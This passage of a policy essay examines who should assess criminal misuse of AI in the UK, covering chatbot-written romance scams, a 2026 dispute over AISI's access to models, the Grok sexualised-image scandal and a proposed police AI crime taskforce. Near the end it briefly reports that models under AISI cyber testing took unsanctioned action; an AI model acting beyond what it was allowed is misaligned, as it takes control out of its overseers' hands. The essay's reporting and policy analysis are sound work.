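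Police could learn more by seizing the offender's phone or computer, but this is difficult when the offender works in a compound in another country. Investigators may also have little reason to check whether a model was used, because the offence under the Fraud Act is the same whether or not a model helped to write the lie.

Police data are much better on losses, although many victims never report them. The totals are still hard to interpret. Reports of romance fraud were about 14% higher in calendar year 2025 than in the 2024/25 financial year, though the two periods overlap by three months, and the average loss fell from roughly £11,200 to £9,500.

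Cheaper AI labour could produce that pattern by making it worthwhile to target people with less money. But the same pattern could appear if a publicity campaign persuaded victims of smaller frauds to come forward, or if banks stopped more of the large payments. The figures don't show which of these explanations is right because nobody reliably records which cases involved AI.

### One romance scam from both sides

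Suppose a widower in Leeds meets "Anna" on a dating app. She writes to him every day for six weeks, and then he sends her £11,000 for a hospital bill. The person behind the profile works in a scam compound, speaks little English and uses a commercial chatbot to write every message.

Institutes are better placed than developers to assess whether AI in general helps with a scam, although a developer may have better evidence about its own model. If a scammer pastes a widower's replies into a commercial chatbot and asks for answers, the developer's records might show that the model helped. AISI can't see that conversation, but it can run the same requests through many models to find out whether another one would have done as well. This matters for policy because, if a free model writes equally good messages, a refusal by the commercial chatbot would only make the scammer switch models.

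Only the developer has a good chance of knowing whether someone is using its model for romance scams. A single affectionate message reveals little, but an investigator at the developer might notice one account carrying on forty romances under different names. AISI has no comparable view of account activity. The police know about the victim and have the details of the bank account that received his money, but they don't know which chatbot the scammer used. If the scammer had also pasted those bank details into the chatbot, the police and the developer could link the fraud to the chatbot account, provided one of them asked the other.

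It is harder to tell whether the model increases losses, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose victims lose £40 million a year to scams that used AI. Perfect records from every developer would establish that figure, but not how much victims would have lost anyway. If they would have lost £30 million of it to scammers writing their own messages, AI added £10 million.

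One way to estimate the rest would be to track payments to a scam network after a developer closes its accounts. Banks and police could compare these with payments to similar networks that kept their access. A lasting fall would suggest that the model had helped the network. If payments recovered within a week, the network had probably found a substitute, which would mean that the model added little to what was already available. No single body has the data to do this. The developer knows when it closed the accounts, the banks can trace the payments and the police know which victims belong to which network.

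### The September 2026 dispute over access

A developer can examine its own model at any stage of training, with or without safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share anything. AISI depends on companies' goodwill, which was not enough in September 2026.

The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had just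 launched.

The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the request and the return of access. On 12 October the UK Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest models.

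A delay of 17 days hardly matters for assessing fraud, because fraudsters can't use an unreleased model either, and AISI can test the model as soon as it goes on sale. Early access is much more valuable for assessing cyberattacks, where defenders may need to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

The access AISI most needs from companies for its crime work includes versions of models without refusals, details of how filters work and records of actual misuse. Companies can refuse to provide this at any time, even after release. Without it, AISI can still measure how much help an ordinary customer would get, but it will struggle to tell a model that refuses from one that is incapable, which was already a weakness of its fraud study.

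The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents or any action when a company disagrees with a public assessment. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, and called for reforms to close each one. Two months earlier, Chi Onwurah had asked the government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The government has taken few steps towards making cooperation compulsory. In November the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and the following month the Business Secretary rejected compulsory independent testing.

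The Business Secretary's fear of losing overseas technology is partly justified, so a narrower power might be more realistic. Ministers could require companies that already sell AI services in the UK to provide AISI with statistics on the fraud they detect, which would be much less burdensome than handing over an unreleased model.

### Rival and open-weight models

Developers' frontier frameworks and threat intelligence reports deal mainly with their own models, but offenders can use any developer's models. AISI's fraud study compared models from rival companies with uncensored ones. A developer reviewing only its own models could not have made that comparison.

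AISI also doesn't need permission to download an open-weight model. This matters more as these models improve. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt. It adds that most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

A developer could run the same tests, but if OpenAI announced that a competitor's free model worked very well for romance scams, people would reasonably question its motives. OpenAI would also have little commercial reason to repeat the test every few months.

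This work also does not require a government, as Squire's cheap experiment with a furniture scam showed. An institute can add police expertise and, in principle, repeat studies regularly, although AISI had not repeated its fraud study by late October.

AISI also has few options when it finds that an open-weight model is dangerous, since neither it nor the developer can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Banks and police could still use the results to prepare for the kinds of fraud the model makes easier.

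### What happened with Grok

A scandal over sexualised images made with Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 is a useful test of whether developers can judge these risks themselves. Grok is an AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on his social media platform, X. Users asked it to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), people had apparently used Grok in this way for some time, but the surge reportedly followed the introduction of a "spicy mode" for images and video. Researchers cited by Bloomberg estimated that users were making up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. If that peak rate had continued for a day, users would have made about 160,000.

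Accounts of the safeguards differ. Taylor Wessing writes that Grok's image generator appeared to have none against intimate and nudified images, unlike OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, and that its terms of use put obligations on users. The technology news site DIGIT reports that spicy mode allowed revealing clothes and sexualised poses but not full nudity. If DIGIT is right, xAI had considered which sexual images to allow and chose a limit that still allowed serious harm.

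Journalists and outside researchers brought the problem to public attention. AI Forensics, a French nonprofit, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images AI Forensics examined contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people presented as women. According to DIGIT, the researchers also found altered images of children, some under five.

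Outsiders could count the images because Grok's account posted them publicly on X, which was unusual. If people had made the same images in a private app, outsiders would have seen only those that users later shared, and xAI might have been the only organisation able to measure the problem.

Regulators then moved quickly. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Ofcom says it opened a formal investigation on 12 January and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began investigating X and xAI soon afterwards.

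Each investigation covers only part of the problem. Ofcom is looking at whether X did enough to stop the images from spreading on its platform and to remove them quickly. It will also check whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). The ICO comes closer to judging the AI system itself, because it is examining, among other things, whether xAI built suitable safeguards into Grok's design, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok*.

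These bodies have powers that AISI lacks. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*. X said it had introduced measures to address the problem after Ofcom intervened. But formal penalties take much longer than a product change. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) reports that the Ofcom and Commission investigations were still open on 30 March. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

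AISI doesn't appear to have helped find or investigate the images. It had published its voluntary guidance with Thorn only eight days before the period AI Forensics studied, and had announced no tests of image generators.

The law prevented AISI from testing whether Grok would make sexual images of children. AISI could probably have tested Grok on photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, which would have been enough to show the safeguards were weak. It could then have told xAI and ministers, but it couldn't have ordered xAI to switch the feature off.

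The episode is strong evidence against leaving these decisions entirely to developers, because xAI had the most control over Grok and still released the feature with inadequate protection. It is weaker evidence about developers in general. If Taylor Wessing's comparison is right, two of xAI's competitors had stronger safeguards without a regulator forcing them to. Protection still varied by company, and victims could not choose which company's tool someone used on their photograph.

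It also doesn't show that an institute would have done better. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without consent, and spoke of standing up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Musk. His examples of action against these harms were laws and political pressure. He mentioned AISI later in the speech, as a source of technical expertise.

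### Incentives, secrecy and changing priorities

A developer can sometimes deal with a problem the day it finds it, but it may lose customers by doing so. For example, a filter strict enough to catch most scam messages would also annoy people writing to their actual partners. Developers still have reasons to act, including their reputations and the risk of prosecution or a fine. These reasons are stronger for CSAM than for fraud, where the public rarely learns which model the offender used.

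AISI doesn't sell a model, so it loses no sales by reporting that one is dangerous. But it needs companies to keep cooperating, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. Public bodies can also have closer ties to the industry, so government ownership doesn't guarantee independence. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, intended to remain chair of the government research agency ARIA while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint concerned ARIA, not AISI.

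Secrecy makes the AI Security Institute's work harder to judge. The institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because they are sensitive. That is a good reason to withhold prompts, but not basic facts such as the size of its expert panels. Developers are no more open about how they detect scams, so the institute could fairly easily gain an advantage over them by publishing more.

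Its priorities also depend on ministers. When the government announced the criminal misuse team in February 2025, it gave CSAM as its example. The Cabinet Office statement of 12 October 2026 is mainly about cyber defence, incidents involving autonomous agents, and ways of reporting serious failures and near misses. Seven weeks later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) put human control of AI first, with particular attention to the possibility that AI systems could soon improve themselves without human direction.

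Neither statement lists fraud or CSAM as a priority. The most relevant part of the November statement is a principle that AI should stay out of "the hands of bad actors". It also mentions another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, without specifying a share for work on crime.

The change has reasons beyond political fashion. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned the Prime Minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. If its researchers believe this, they have good reason to spend their time on it. But romance scams will continue in the meantime, and a small group of experts can't do everything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical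 staff, whom they regard as its most critical asset.

An institute's own tests can also cause harm. AISI's did in July 2026, when models it was testing took unsanctioned action, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

### A taskforce inside the National Crime Agency

The study from Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute proposes giving some of this work to a third body, an AI Crime Taskforce in the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's fight against serious and organised crime. Lancaster University says the taskforce would collect data from across UK law enforcement and log how criminal groups use AI. It would also work with national security and industry partners to make AI harder for criminals to adopt, and help police use AI to disrupt them.

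The log is the most valuable part of the proposal. Police know the victim but not the model, and the log would start to connect them with developers, who may know only the model. In the Leeds case, a developer could send the taskforce the bank details it found in the scammer's account, and the taskforce could search for them in victims' reports. Police, unlike AISI, can also seek a court order for a suspect's chat records.

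The taskforce would also miss some criminal uses of AI. It would learn mostly about groups that police were already investigating, and offenders who run uncensored models on their own computers would leave no records with a developer. Under the proposal, it would sit in the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit, which could easily prioritise hacking over romance scams. The City of London Police already leads nationally on fraud, so the government would need to decide which body receives the data and which acts on it.

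AISI would still have to do the testing, because a log of past crimes can't show what next month's model will be able to do. But the log would help AISI choose what to test. If police kept finding the same open-weight model on seized computers, AISI could test that model first.

The taskforce still appears to be only a proposal. Neither the October nor the November statement mentions it. The October statement does mention the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, but that is a different body with a much wider brief. Police could begin without a new organisation by adding two questions to their fraud records, asking whether investigators found evidence of AI use and which model or app it was. Many answers would be "unknown" at first, but even a few hundred confirmed cases would give AISI a better basis for choosing its tests than it has now.
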